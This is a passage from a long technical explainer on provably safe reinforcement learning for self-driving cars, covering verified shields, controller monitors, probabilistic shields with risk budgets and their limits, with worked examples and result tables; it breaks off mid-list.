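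$$r\ge\frac{v^2}{2A}\rightarrow\Big[\big((a:=A\,\cup\,?G;a:=-B\,\cup\,?v{=}0;a:=0);\,c:=0;\,\{r'=v,v'=a,c'=1\,\&\,c\le T\}\big)^*\Big]\,r\ge0.$$

The variable $c$ is a clock. (The published formula has no reset $c:=0$, but without one the loop could not run for longer than $T$ in total.) Braking is always allowed, but closing the gap is allowed only when a condition $G$, called a *guard*, holds.

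To find $G$, suppose the follower closes the gap for the full time $T$. The relative speed is then $v-BT$ and the gap is $r+vT-\tfrac12BT^2$. If the follower brakes from there, it uses up $(v-BT)^2/(2A)$ metres before the gap stops shrinking. That much distance has to be left:

$$G:\qquad r+vT-\tfrac12BT^2\;\ge\;\frac{(v-BT)^2}{2A}.$$

With $A=5$ m/s², $B=2$ m/s² and $T=0.5$ s, a follower closing in at 5 m/s would be closing in at 6 m/s after half a second of acceleration, and the gap would be 2.75 m shorter. Braking until the gap stopped shrinking would take another $36/10=3.6$ m, so the guard allows acceleration only if the gap is at least 6.35 m. The follower may accelerate at a gap of 20 m, which would leave 17.25 m for braking, but not at 5 m, which would leave only 2.25 m. If it accelerated at 5 m and then braked fully, it would still hit the leader at a relative speed of 3.7 m/s. Braking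 at once would be safe at 5 m, since it takes only 2.5 m.

### The proof in three cases

The proof keeps track of one quantity, the margin between the gap and the distance needed to recover:

$$m=r-\frac{v^2}{2A}.$$

The initial condition is $m\ge0$. Since $v^2/(2A)$ is never negative, $m\ge0$ also implies $r\ge0$, which is the safety limit. We must still show that no round of the loop makes the margin negative. The margin's rate of change is $m'=v(1-a/A)$, and we check it for each of the three actions.

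- **Braking, $a=A$.** The rate is zero, so the margin stays exactly as it was.
- **Closing the gap, $a=-B$.** The margin shrinks while the cars approach each other and grows while they move apart. Because $v$ only decreases during this action, the margin may rise and then fall, but never the other way round. Its lowest value is therefore at the beginning or the end. The previous round took care of the beginning, and $G$ takes care of the end.
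- **Holding, $a=0$.** The model allows this only at $v=0$, and then nothing changes.

A condition that is true at the start and stays true after every round is called a *loop invariant*. Here the invariant is $m\ge0$, and the states that satisfy it form a safe set. The safety limit $r\ge0$ would not work as an invariant, because it also allows inevitable collision states, such as closing in at 5 m/s from 1 m behind the leader. Finding an invariant takes insight into the driving problem, but checking one is routine by comparison, and KeYmaera X automates most of it.

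### From the proof to a check while driving

The car needs a yes or no for each proposed action. A method called ModelPlex, which KeYmaera X includes, translates the control part of the formula into plain arithmetic and proves that the translation is correct. The result is a *controller monitor*. For cruise control it amounts to

$$a=A\;\;\vee\;\;(a=-B\wedge G)\;\;\vee\;\;(a=0\wedge v=0).$$

The monitor also checks that the control program has not changed $r$ or $v$, since software can choose an acceleration but can't move the leader further away. Some translations produce a stricter condition than necessary, so the monitor may reject a safe action, but it never approves one that the proof does not cover.

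In Justified Speculative Control, the monitor serves as a pre-shield. At a closing speed of 5 m/s, it allows braking and accelerating when the gap is 20 m, but only braking when the gap is 5 m. The proof doesn't rank the allowed actions, and Fulton and Platzer leave it to the learner to choose the one that saves time or fuel.

### Why any learning algorithm will do

The safety theorem for Justified Speculative Control guarantees that every state the car visits while learning satisfies the safety limit, provided that the safety formula has been proved and the surroundings move as the formula's equations describe.

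The theorem does not depend on the learner, because every permitted action preserves the loop invariant until the next decision. The learner may even explore by picking permitted actions at random. The same reasoning covers the finished policy if the monitor stays in place. Fulton and Platzer also extend the theorem to a policy taken out of the training loop, provided it comes with a fallback known to be safe.

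When the set of permitted actions is empty, the learning process as mathematically defined stops, and the theorem remains true because no further state follows. But a real car would still be moving. The cruise control model avoids this problem because it always permits braking.

Using relative coordinates in which only the follower sets the relative acceleration also assumes that the leader drives at constant speed, which is easy to overlook. Suppose the follower accelerates at the smallest permitted gap, 6.35 m, and half a second later is 3.6 m behind the leader and closing in at 6 m/s. If the leader now brakes at 3 m/s², the follower's braking at 5 m/s² reduces the closing speed by only 2 m/s each second. The follower would need 9 m to stop closing in, so it hits the leader at a relative speed of 4.6 m/s. The same sequence starting from 20 m would have ended safely, but only because the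 gap was well above the minimum.

Developers can put such uncertainty into the model, which makes the guards stricter. In their review, Fulton and Platzer model a car approaching a fixed obstacle with an unknown disturbance added to its acceleration. Without a disturbance, a car driving at 8 m/s may accelerate if the obstacle is more than 14.4 m away, assuming it can accelerate at 2 m/s² and brake at 4 m/s², with half a second between decisions. If the disturbance can reach 1 m/s², roughly the effect of a 10% downhill slope, the required distance rises to 19.4 m.

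### No crashes, and hardly any following

Fulton and Platzer tested the method in a cruise control simulator whose motion matched the model. They trained one ordinary Q-learner and one that could choose only permitted actions. Then they ran each finished policy from 12,848 starting states, leaving out those from which even full braking leads to a crash. A run could end with a crash, with the follower losing the leader, or with steady following.

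| Learner | Training steps | Crash | Fell behind | Steady following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained | 1,000 | 0 | 12,559 | 289 |
| Constrained | 100,000 | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Ordinary | 1,000 | 10,644 | 2,162 | 42 |
| Ordinary | 100,000 | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |

The constrained learner did not crash during training either. The theorem guarantees that it won't crash, so the crash count doesn't measure how well it drives. A follower that always brakes would also never crash, but it would lose the leader from all 12,848 starts. The constrained learner avoided losing the leader from only 473 of them, or 3.7%.

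In Fulton and Platzer's table, the constrained learner fell behind from 12,375 starts and the ordinary learner from 2,284, although they write that the constrained learner fell behind less often. They are right that it reached steady following more often, but much of that advantage comes from the ordinary learner crashing from 82% of the starts. Among runs that did not crash, the constrained learner reached steady following in 3.7% and the ordinary one in 3.1%. After 10,000 steps, the constrained learner's share was lower, at 2.4% against 4.0%. The constraint mostly replaced crashes with falling behind the leader, so the evidence that it also speeds up learning is weak.

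Neither learner had much training. If each start is a separate state with three actions, the learner's table has at least 38,544 entries, and 100,000 steps would update each entry fewer than three times on average. A better learning algorithm might perform far better with the same permitted actions.

The permitted set may also have contributed. Its actions are proven safe, but it can exclude other safe actions. In the model, the follower may hold its relative speed only if that speed is zero. At a gap of 20 m and a closing speed of 5 m/s, it may therefore brake or accelerate but not hold that speed, even though doing so for half a second would leave a gap of 17.5 m, and 2.5 m is enough.

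Adding "the gap never exceeds 100 m" to the safety limit would make losing the leader a violation as well. But the guards would then have to forbid braking in some states, and the proof relies on braking being available in every state.

### Proving the neural network itself

Instead of shielding a network on the road, developers can examine the finished network $g$ beforehand and show that, from every state $s$ in the safe set, its chosen action would pass the controller monitor:

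$$\text{invariant}(s)\rightarrow\text{monitor}(s,g(s)).$$

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) proves that a network with this property inherits the original guarantee for unlimited time and needs no shield. The property is hard to check in practice because most tools for verifying networks accept only linear conditions, and guards contain squared speeds. Teuber and colleagues' tool encloses the curves between straight lines, uses an existing verifier to search for violations, and then checks each region the verifier flags against the exact formula.

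Teuber and colleagues' cruise control model still has a leader at constant speed, but it lets the follower coast when there is room and choose any acceleration between its limits. With partial braking, the margin can fall and then rise within a round, so a check of the final state can miss a collision. Suppose full braking is 5 m/s², and a follower 0.65 m behind the leader, closing in at 2 m/s, brakes at only 3 m/s² for one second. The cars touch after about 0.6 seconds, but the calculated gap at the end of the second is 0.15 m and growing, so the check would pass. The guard therefore has an extra condition for the middle of the round.

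They analysed cruise control networks in 47 to 300 seconds each. One network, with four layers of 64 units, chose unsafe actions on about 3% of its inputs. They retrained it with extra practice in those regions, and the tool then certified it everywhere except at gaps to the car ahead below 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 100, which an emergency-braking backup could cover. The limits on acceleration and braking were both 100, which in m/s² would be about ten times what a road car can manage, so the result demonstrates the method rather than a usable controller.

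Network size also limits verification. The largest networks that Teuber and colleagues verified had 270 units and issued collision warnings for aircraft, and networks that process camera images are far larger. A shield can be used with a network of any size.

In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) use a neural network as the equations of motion. This makes the model more flexible, but the guarantee is weaker. They prove that a controller stays safe for a fixed number of steps, whereas a loop invariant covers the whole trip. If a controller decides ten times a second, a proof for 50 steps covers five seconds of driving. They trained controllers for lane following, obstacle avoidance and drone flight, and verified up to ten times as many steps as earlier methods. In simulation, the controllers also stayed safe well beyond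 the verified period.

### A leader that may brake at any time

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) gives the most complete driving proof in this line of work. It covers a single motorway lane with another car ahead or behind. That car may change its acceleration at any time, within fixed limits. The automated car's reaction time and braking force may vary within bounds. KeYmaera X checked the main proof for the following car in about 15 seconds and 21,000 steps.

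For a follower that keeps moving until its next decision, the guard on an acceleration $a$ is the RSS minimum gap, with $T$ as the response time and $a$ as the acceleration during it. Each action has its own minimum gap under the guard, whereas RSS uses a single gap based on the worst acceleration. With Hasuo's example values, a follower at 30 m/s behind a leader at 25 m/s may accelerate at 2 m/s² if the gap is above 87.1 m, and may hold its speed if the gap is above 82.4 m. Between 73.4 and 82.4 m, it must brake, at least gently.

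Koopman and colleagues had found the RSS gap too short when the follower's brakes are stronger than the leader's. Prebet and colleagues' formula excludes that case by explicitly assuming that the other car can brake at least as hard as the automated car is guaranteed to brake. A sound prover could not have proved the formula without some such assumption, because the formula would then cover a run in which the cars collide.

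They then trained a network to brake, coast or accelerate in highway-env, a widely used motorway simulator. The verifier found 14,917 regions of unsafe decisions. Simulations started from those regions produced 538 crashes in the simulator's normal traffic and 3,593 when the car ahead made an emergency stop. The simulator's other cars rarely brake hard, so training had rarely included the situation the proof covers.

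Prebet and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which the leader braked hard and every run started inside the safe set. The network alone crashed in 99.6% of them and earned an average reward of 5.4. With a Justified Speculative Control shield, it never crashed and its average reward rose to 16.5. A post-shield that substitutes braking did equally well on both measures. A shielded driver can therefore be useful as well as safe, at least when its network has already learned to drive in ordinary traffic.

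A second network, trained with frequent sudden braking, had no crashes in 1,000 test runs with a braking leader. The verifier still found 11,059 unsafe regions, and simulations started from those regions produced 8,713 crashes in the same kind of traffic. In 40 of these simulations, the car would have crashed even with full braking, which contradicts the proof. The simulator's coarse time step caused this discrepancy. With a finer step, those crashes disappeared, but almost all of the crashes caused by the network's driving remained.

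### Letting a computer find the permitted actions

In all these examples, somebody had to devise the guards and the invariant. *CESAR* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2023) automates that step. The developer supplies the equations of motion, the available actions and the safety limit, and leaves blanks for the guards and the safe set. The program fills the blanks by treating control as a game, in which a state belongs to the safe set if the controller has a strategy that keeps the system safe forever.

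One of their examples is a train at position $p$ that must stop before a point $e$. The program first asks from where braking alone is enough, which gives $e-p>v^2/(2B)$, with $B$ now the train's braking rate. The train may accelerate if it will still satisfy this condition after another $T$ seconds:

$$e-p>vT+\tfrac12AT^2+\frac{(v+AT)^2}{2B}.$$

Like the guard for cruise control, this one compares the distance covered before the next decision with the room to recover.

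A program asked only for a provably safe answer could return an empty safe set, which would be correct but would never let a train leave. Kabra and colleagues therefore require that every state in the safe set has at least one permitted action, and they look for the largest safe set with the most permissive guards. Their program solved eight test problems in 14 to 49 seconds each, and KeYmaera X confirmed all eight solutions. For six of them, Kabra and colleagues also showed that no larger permitted set exists. Such a result would show whether a learner falls behind because of its guards or its own choices.

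Their first program could not handle surroundings that actively work against the controller, such as a car ahead that brakes without warning. *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to these cases. The new program took 91 seconds to find the permitted actions for following such a car, a problem that neither its predecessor nor a competing tool could solve. The solution is a formula that keeps braking power and reaction time as symbols, so a car could insert different values on a wet road without a new proof.

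Computing with symbols is slow. On 25 generated problems in which a drone had to reach a target around obstacles, the new program solved 17 and reached the 20-minute time limit on the other eight. The competing tool, which works with fixed numbers, solved all 25. The symbolic method depends on a step called quantifier elimination, whose worst-case running time grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables. Following one car involves only a few variables, but a junction adds several for each road user.

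## Keeping the probability of a collision below a limit

A shield that forbids all risk can stop traffic on a street lined with parked cars, and it can even leave a car with no permitted action. Suppose a car is waiting to turn left, and the model gives every motorist a tiny chance of failing to brake. The chance of a collision in one step is 1 in 10 million if the car stands still, 1 in a million if it edges forward, and 1 in 20 if it pulls out in front of an approaching car. Such a shield would forbid all three actions, so Bouton and colleagues accept a small risk. With a limit of 1 in 10,000, a shield can permit standing still and edging forward but forbid pulling out.

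To apply such a limit, the developer has to know the MDP's transition probabilities, but with a robust MDP a range for each is enough.

### Scoring an action by its safest continuation

The risk of an action depends on what the car does afterwards. Braking gently towards an occupied crosswalk is harmless if the car brakes harder a moment later, and otherwise it may be fatal. Bouton and colleagues therefore give each action a score $P_{\max}(s,a)$. This is the probability of keeping the safety limit if the car takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then drives as safely as possible. The shield permits the actions whose score is above a threshold $\lambda$:

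$$\text{Act}(s)=\{a \mid P_{\max}(s,a)>\lambda\}.$$

If no action qualifies, the car follows the safest policy, which always takes the action with the highest score.

For the left turn, the safety limit is $\neg\text{collision}\;\mathsf U\;\text{goal}$, meaning that the car reaches a point 20 m from the junction without colliding first. A method called *value iteration* computes the scores. Goal states start with the value 1 and all others with 0, and the computer then repeats the update

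$$P_{k+1}(s,a)=\sum_{s'}\Pr(s'\mid s,a)\,\max_{a'}P_k(s',a')$$

until the numbers settle. The update resembles the equation for $Q$, with the probability of success in place of the return. Collision states keep the value 0 because the car can't reach the goal from them.

In an invented example, the waiting car faces either a short or a long gap in the oncoming traffic. If it goes, it collides with probability 0.05 in a short gap and 0.001 in a long one. If it waits, the next gap is equally likely to be short or long.

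| Round | Go in a short gap | Go in a long gap | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.999 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.999 | 0.9745 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.999 | 0.9868 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.999 | 0.9929 |
| Final value | 0.95 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

The score for waiting rises because each round adds another chance of a long gap. With a threshold of 0.99, the car has to wait when the gap is short and may wait or go when it is long. With a threshold of 0.9999, no action meets the threshold, so the car falls back on the safest policy, which is to wait for a long gap and then go.

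The scores are accurate only if the probabilities used to compute them are accurate. If going in a long gap actually leads to a collision 2% of the time, a car that obeys the 0.99 threshold and goes only in long gaps completes the turn safely with probability 0.98. Bouton and colleagues therefore stress that the model must be conservative.

### The left turn on a grid

Value iteration needs a finite list of states, but positions and speeds vary continuously. Bouton and colleagues divided positions into steps of 2 m, vehicle speeds into steps of 2 m/s and walking speeds into steps of 1 m/s. This gave 204 states for the automated car, 793 for the other car and 145 for the pedestrian. Between grid points, the program takes a weighted average of the neighbouring scores. A stricter threshold can offset the error this introduces, and Bouton and colleagues set theirs at 0.9999.

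The simulated motorist yields to pedestrians and when turning left, and otherwise follows a standard car-following formula, with a random −1, 0 or +1 m/s² added to the acceleration. If the other car or the pedestrian is absent, one has a 70% chance of appearing at the next step.

Solving the problem for all three road users together would mean covering about 23 million combinations of states. Bouton and colleagues instead solved one problem with only the other car (about 162,000 combinations) and one with only the pedestrian (about 30,000). In the full scene, the shield permits an action only if it qualifies in both problems. If no action does, the car brakes hard, which the researchers describe as always safe in this scenario.

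The shortcut weakens the guarantee because each score is based on the best continuation for avoiding one road user. Stopping may be the safest response to the pedestrian, but clearing the junction may be the safest response to the other car. An action can then pass both tests even though no single continuation avoids both road users.

They trained a small neural network for a million steps with the shield and another without it. For comparison, they tested hand-written driving rules and a driver that picks permitted actions at random. The table gives the collision rate and the average number of steps per turn over 10,000 simulated runs.

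| Driver | Pedestrian only | Car only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random permitted actions | 0.00%, 77.1 | 0.00%, 76.3 | 0.00%, 87.3 |
| Hand-written rules | 0.05%, 41.8 | 2.18%, 26.6 | 3.62%, 42.1 |
| Learned without shield | 0.63%, 22.7 | 0.20%, 14.8 | 0.96%, 22.2 |
| Learned with shield | 0.00%, 17.2 | 0.00%, 22.4 | 0.00%, 28.5 |

The safety comes from the shield, since the random driver has learned nothing and still never crashes. Learning cuts the time for the full scene by two thirds. In that scene, the shielded driver takes about 28% longer than the unshielded one, but it is faster when only a pedestrian is present. It also never crashed during training and collected as much reward as the unshielded driver.

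### Small risks add up

Bouton and colleagues write that their specification holds both during training and when the finished policy runs. But the threshold applies to one decision at a time, and each score is calculated as if the car will drive as safely as possible from then on, although the learner can take another small risk at the next step.

Suppose a street has 100 parked vans. Passing a van slowly is always safe, but passing one fast leads to a collision with probability 0.01, because someone may step out from behind it. Passing the first van fast scores 0.99, since the car could pass all the others slowly, so a shield that permits scores of at least 0.99 allows it. Passing each later van fast also scores 0.99, because the score doesn't include risks the car has already taken. The shield therefore allows the car to pass every van fast, although the probability of no collision falls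 to $0.99^2\approx0.98$ after two vans and $0.99^{100}\approx0.37$ after all 100, which makes a crash more likely than not.

The rule does guarantee a weaker limit. Each permitted action can raise the lowest achievable risk by at most $1-\lambda$, and the fallback doesn't raise it at all. If the car starts in a state with a permitted action, the total risk is therefore at most $1-\lambda$ times the average number of decisions. For the left turn with one other car, the shielded driver needed 22.4 steps on average, so the guaranteed limit is about 0.22%, whereas the stated limit is 0.01%. For the random driver, the guaranteed limit is 0.76%.

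The simulations went much better than that, presumably because most permitted actions in this scene add hardly any risk. But 10,000 runs without a collision are too few to confirm a rate of 0.01%, and Bouton and colleagues say collisions may occur with more simulations.

The rule also doesn't ensure that the car completes the turn, which the formula requires. In the example with the gaps, waiting always scores 0.999 because the car could still go later. A driver that waits forever therefore passes a threshold of 0.99 at every step but satisfies the formula with probability zero.

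A whole family of shields shares this weakness. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) introduced the probabilistic shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* and tested it on the arcade game Pac-Man and on service robots, where it reduced the number of episodes needed for learning by orders of magnitude. Their type of shield, now called a δ-shield, compares an action's lowest achievable risk with the lowest achievable risk in the present state, and blocks the action if the ratio exceeds a limit chosen by the developer. This comparison is local too, and Heck and colleagues found that it can also be too strict. If some action has no risk, any positive risk is infinitely larger, so the shield blocks every risky action whatever the limit.

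Researchers still use local rules because they need little computation. The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) looks a fixed number of steps ahead and leaves out accumulated risk to keep the computation manageable. According to the paper, the car may therefore reach a state where the guarantee no longer holds.

An older method avoids this accumulation of risk by verifying a complete policy instead of single actions. Mason, Calinescu and colleagues (2017), in *Assured Reinforcement Learning for Safety-Critical Applications*, first build an abstract MDP, which merges similar states and replaces series of small actions with single large ones. A program then searches for policies that meet the safety limits in this smaller model, using the model checker PRISM to calculate each policy's risk over a complete run. An engineer picks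 one of these policies before training. The calculated risk already includes every step, but the learner may take only actions that fit the chosen high-level plan.

The method also relies on the abstract model representing everything relevant to safety correctly. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Formally Verified Abstract Policies* (Mason, 2018) adds a procedure for revising the model when the learner's experience contradicts it. The two test cases were a flag-collecting game with security cameras and a system that guides people with dementia through washing their hands.

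### No shield can permit every safe policy

Alshiekh and colleagues showed that when the limit is zero, a shield can enforce it and still permit every safe policy. Heck and colleagues prove that for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are MDPs in which no shield can do both.

The proof needs only two situations. In driving terms, suppose a car rounds a bend and there is either a stopped truck or a fallen tree ahead, each with probability 0.5. In both situations, braking is safe and driving on is fatal. The limit on the overall probability of a fatal crash is 0.5, which is far too high for real driving but keeps the arithmetic simple.

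| Policy | Truck | Tree | Total risk | Within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | brake | brake | 0 | yes |
| B | drive on | brake | 0.5 | yes |
| C | brake | drive on | 0.5 | yes |
| D | drive on | drive on | 1 | no |

A shield that never interferes with a safe policy has to let policy B drive on at the truck and policy C drive on at the tree. But the car meets only one of the obstacles on any one trip. When a driver is about to drive on at the truck, the shield can't distinguish B from D, because they differ only in what they would do at the tree. So it lets D drive on in both situations, and D always crashes. To stop D, the shield has to forbid driving on in at least one situation, which interferes with B or C.

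The problem also arises when the limit is low. If the truck and the tree each appear on 1 trip in 10,000 and the limit is also 1 in 10,000, a shield can again allow the fatal action in either situation but not in both. More computing power doesn't help, because the missing information is about situations that this trip never reached.

### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

A shield can at least keep a running total of the risk over the trip it observes. Heck and colleagues define two such totals, which make different assumptions about the situations the car didn't meet.

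The *optimistic* shield assumes that the driver would have acted as safely as possible there. Let $R(s)$ be the lowest achievable probability of a crash from state $s$, and $R(s,a)$ the lowest achievable probability after action $a$. The *incurred risk* up to step $t$ is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{t}\Pr(h_k)\,\big(R(s_k,a_k)-R(s_k)\big),$$

where $\Pr(h_k)$ is the probability of the path that led to step $k$. The shield permits an action as long as this sum is no larger than the limit minus $R(s_0)$, the risk that even the safest driver has to take. After that, it permits only the safest actions.

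One of Heck and colleagues' examples can be adapted to a short drive past two parked vans and a blind exit. Passing a van fast causes a crash with probability 0.1, and passing slowly never does. The exit carries a crash risk of 0.1 whatever the car does. If the limit for the whole drive is 0.2, the car can pass one van fast, for a total risk of 0.19, but not both, which would raise the risk to 0.271.

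The safest driver has a risk of 0.1, and the optimistic shield can allow another 0.1. Passing the first van fast raises the lowest achievable risk by 0.09, from 0.1 to 0.19, so the shield permits it. The car reaches the second van with probability 0.9, so passing that one fast too would add $0.9\times0.09=0.081$. The total increase would be 0.171, which is more than the 0.1 allowed, so the car has to slow down.

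The *pessimistic* shield instead starts from the risk of the most dangerous driver, here 0.271, and tracks how much the actual choices have reduced it. It permits no risk until the reduction is at least $0.271-0.2=0.071$. Passing the first van slowly reduces the risk by 0.081, so the car may then pass the second one fast. Both shields keep the car within the limit in this example, but the slow pass comes at the start of the drive with the pessimistic shield and at the end with the other.

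The optimistic shield never interferes with a safe policy, but it may let the risk exceed the limit. At the bend, it allows driving on at both the truck and the tree, because each adds exactly 0.5 to the risk. It therefore allows policy D, whose total risk is 1. The pessimistic shield forbids driving on in both situations. It always keeps the risk within the limit, but it blocks many safe policies.

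The *saturated* shields lie between them. A saturated shield keeps within the limit but would break it if it permitted even one more policy. At the bend, one saturated shield lets the driver continue at the truck but not at the tree, and another does the reverse. A third could let the driver choose at random, driving on with probability up to 0.3 at the truck and up to 0.7 at the tree, because $0.5\times0.3+0.5\times0.7=0.5$. Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield exists for every MDP with a limit that some policy can meet, but they have no general algorithm for computing one directly.

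The program starts with a shield that permits only the safest actions, then goes through a log of a driver's past choices. For each choice, it calculates the highest collision risk that any driver could run if the shield also permitted that choice. If the risk is within the limit, the shield permits the choice from then on. The order of the log matters because permitting the driver to continue at the truck leaves too little of the allowed risk to permit the choice at the tree.

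A car without a log can build its shield while driving, provided that it updates the shield only between trips. Updating during a trip can push the probability of a collision above the limit, even though each new shield is safe by itself. If the car met the truck, the updated shield would still allow it to drive on, and the same would happen if it met the tree. A driver following policy D would therefore always be allowed to drive on and would always crash.

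### What the safer shields cost

Heck and colleagues compared these designs on a slippery corridor, two drone delivery tasks and a power management problem in which a system tries to serve many requests before its battery runs out. The table shows some of the results for agents that pursued reward without regard to safety. Each cell gives the probability of failure, followed by the share of actions that the shield left unchanged. The δ-shield here is a variant that compares risks by their difference instead of their ratio.

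| Task and limit | No shield | No added risk | δ-shield | Built while running | Built from a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management, 0.05 | 0.479 | 0.000, 77% | 0.479, 100% | 0.047, 84% | 0.050, 85% |
| Small drone grid, 0.2 | 0.240 | 0.000, 21% | 0.240, 100% | 0.160, 54% | 0.200, 66% |
| Large drone grid, 0.2 | 0.912 | 0.000, 16% | 0.139, 92% | 0.197, 73% | 0.200, 74% |

In the first two tasks, the δ-shield allowed every action and exceeded the limit. In the third, it stayed within the limit and left more actions unchanged than the safe shields did, but a developer could not have relied on that beforehand. The shields built step by step always stayed within the limit, usually close to it. The pessimistic shield was too conservative in practice, and the optimistic one had no advantage over the δ-shield.

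The measurements also show the effect of the impossibility theorem. On the small drone grid, a cautious agent without a shield had a failure probability of 0.014, far below the limit of 0.2, yet the shield built from a log still overruled about one in seven of the agent's choices.

Even the slowest shield answered about 700 queries per second, and a car that decides ten times a second needs only ten. Memory use stayed below 500 MB. Most of the shields built from a log came close to their final share of permitted actions after 40,000 construction steps.

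These shields would be harder to use on a road because they permit a choice after a particular history. Two drives through real traffic hardly ever have the same history, so permissions from one trip would seldom apply to the next. Heck and colleagues also built shields that consider only the present state. For the power management agent in the table, such a shield did slightly better than one with a full history at a limit of 0.2, but on the large drone grid it permitted only the safest actions.

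### A violation budget that the learner divides

At the bend, the shield had no information about what the driver would have done in the other situation. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) solves this by requiring the learner to specify in advance what it would do. The method adds a number $q$ to each state, the highest probability of a collision still allowed from that state. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to uncertain probabilities and calls this number the *violation budget*.

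At the start, $q$ equals the overall limit. At each step the learner chooses an action $a$ together with a budget $q'(s')$ for every state $s'$ that might follow. The shield accepts the choice if

$$\sum_{s'}\Pr(s'\mid s,a)\,q'(s')\le q \qquad\text{and}\qquad q'(s')\ge R(s')\ \text{ for every } s'.$$

The first condition prevents the expected budget from growing. The second ensures that the learner enters each state with at least the budget that the safest driving would need there. A collision state has a budget of 1 because the collision has already happened.

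Suppose the limit on the probability of a collision is 0.01 for the whole street with 100 vans. If the car passes the first van fast, the collision branch alone uses $0.01\times1$, which leaves no budget for continuing, so the car has to pass the other 99 vans slowly. Alternatively, it can pass all 100 vans at a moderate speed with a risk of 0.0001 per van. The total risk is then $1-0.9999^{100}\approx0.00995$, which is within the limit.

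At the bend, the learner starts with a budget of 0.5 and has to divide it before it can detect what is ahead. It can assign 1 to the truck and 0 to the tree, or the reverse, but not 1 to both. The budget in the situation that arises can therefore be higher than the starting budget.

The 2025 paper proves that every policy learned under this shield stays within the overall limit, both during and after training. It also proves that, with exact values of $R$, the best policy under the shield earns as much reward as the best safe policy without it. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem, which applies to shields that receive only the trip so far and the driver's present choice. Here the driver also tells the shield how to divide the risk. The shield therefore doesn't work with every driver, since a finished network that outputs only accelerations doesn't specify that division.

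Value iteration approaches its result from below, so stopping it early gives a probability that is too low. When Bouton and colleagues compute the probability of success, this error makes the shield too strict, as in the example with the gaps, where waiting still scored less than 0.99 after three rounds. If a program instead computes the probability of a collision, stopping early underestimates the risk. Suppose the lowest achievable risk in a state is 0.02 and the program stops at 0.009. The shield would let the car enter that state with a budget of 0.01, which no driver could stay within. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore use a variant of value iteration that yields an upper bound.

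The tests covered a data buffer, several grid worlds and a version of Pac-Man, with probability limits between 0.001 and 0.05. The shielded learner stayed within the limit throughout training in every test. It usually learned slightly more slowly than an unshielded one, and much more slowly in a task where it had to find a detour around lava. Two standard methods that adjust the training to respect a constraint also learned to be safe, but neither optimized the reward in any test.

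A simpler way to divide the budget is to give each step its own allowance. *RECREG* (2026) does this and proves that the total risk stays within the limit if the allowances add up to no more than the limit and the fallback policy is safe enough from the start. With a limit of 1%, the first decision could receive 0.5%, the second 0.25%, and so on. By the tenth decision only about 0.001% would be available, even if the car had taken no risks until then. A learner that divides the budget itself can instead save it for when taking a risk gains the most time.

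A limit on total risk can permit behavior that nobody would accept from a human driver. If a stopped truck appears on 1 trip in 10,000 and the limit is 1 collision in 10,000 trips, a learner that has no other collisions can drive into the truck every time and stay within the limit. A threshold at each step would rule this out, because continuing toward the truck has a score of zero. A developer could combine the two rules, using the limit to control total risk and the threshold to exclude any single action that is too dangerous.

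### Beyond small models

All these guarantees need a list of states with their transition probabilities. The Pac-Man model of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues had more than 100,000 states, even without the coins, which don't affect safety. The left turn with one car and one pedestrian has about 23 million combinations on Bouton and colleagues' coarse grid. Each additional pedestrian would multiply that number by 145.

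Some researchers estimate the risk from experience instead of using the list. *ProSh* (2025) keeps a risk budget but replaces the calculated risk with a learned estimate, so its guarantee depends on the estimate's accuracy. Its theory also focuses on environments without randomness, which excludes most traffic.

Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, assess the safety of whole manoeuvres, such as driving to the next intersection. In their example, a car accelerates towards a green light, which is safe at that moment but may leave too little room to stop when the light turns red. Their program learns the probability that every step of a manoeuvre is safe by multiplying the probabilities for the single steps. If each of ten steps has a 0.99 probability of being safe, the whole manoeuvre has a probability of about 0.90.

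The method was tested in LogiCity, a simulated town on a grid where pedestrians block the shortest route during school hours. When the program learned its safety estimates during training, it had 87% fewer violations than an unshielded learner that chose among the same manoeuvres, and 83% fewer than one trained with a safety constraint. When the estimates were learned beforehand, violations were close to zero.

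The shield makes dangerous choices less likely but doesn't forbid them. Suppose the learner would choose a manoeuvre with a safety score of 0.5 in 90% of cases and a perfectly safe one, with a score of 1, in the other 10%. The shield multiplies each probability by the manoeuvre's safety score, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The learner now chooses the dangerous manoeuvre with probability $0.45/(0.45+0.10)\approx82\%$. A learner that strongly prefers a risky manoeuvre can still choose it most of the time.

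## Checking each manoeuvre on the road, and what to do when none passes

A shield computed in advance needs an answer for every combination of road users that the car might meet, and the left turn alone has millions. Pek, Koschi and Althoff argue in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles* that there would be too many traffic situations to verify beforehand, even after grouping similar ones. They instead propose *online verification*, in which the car checks only its next plan against the traffic around it and repeats the check at every planning step.

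The result is a guarantee of *legal safety*, which *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* defines as the automated car never causing an accident, whatever others do within the traffic rules. The guarantee assumes that other road users keep to the physical limits and rules used in the prediction. If the prediction program described on CommonRoad's *SPOT* page detects during the drive that a road user has broken a rule, it stops assuming that this user will obey that rule, and the user's reachable set grows.

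### One planning step on a motorway

The lane-changing learner of Krasowski and colleagues can move into the left or right lane or stay in its own. Before each choice, a safety layer does the following:

1. SPOT computes the reachable sets of the surrounding vehicles.
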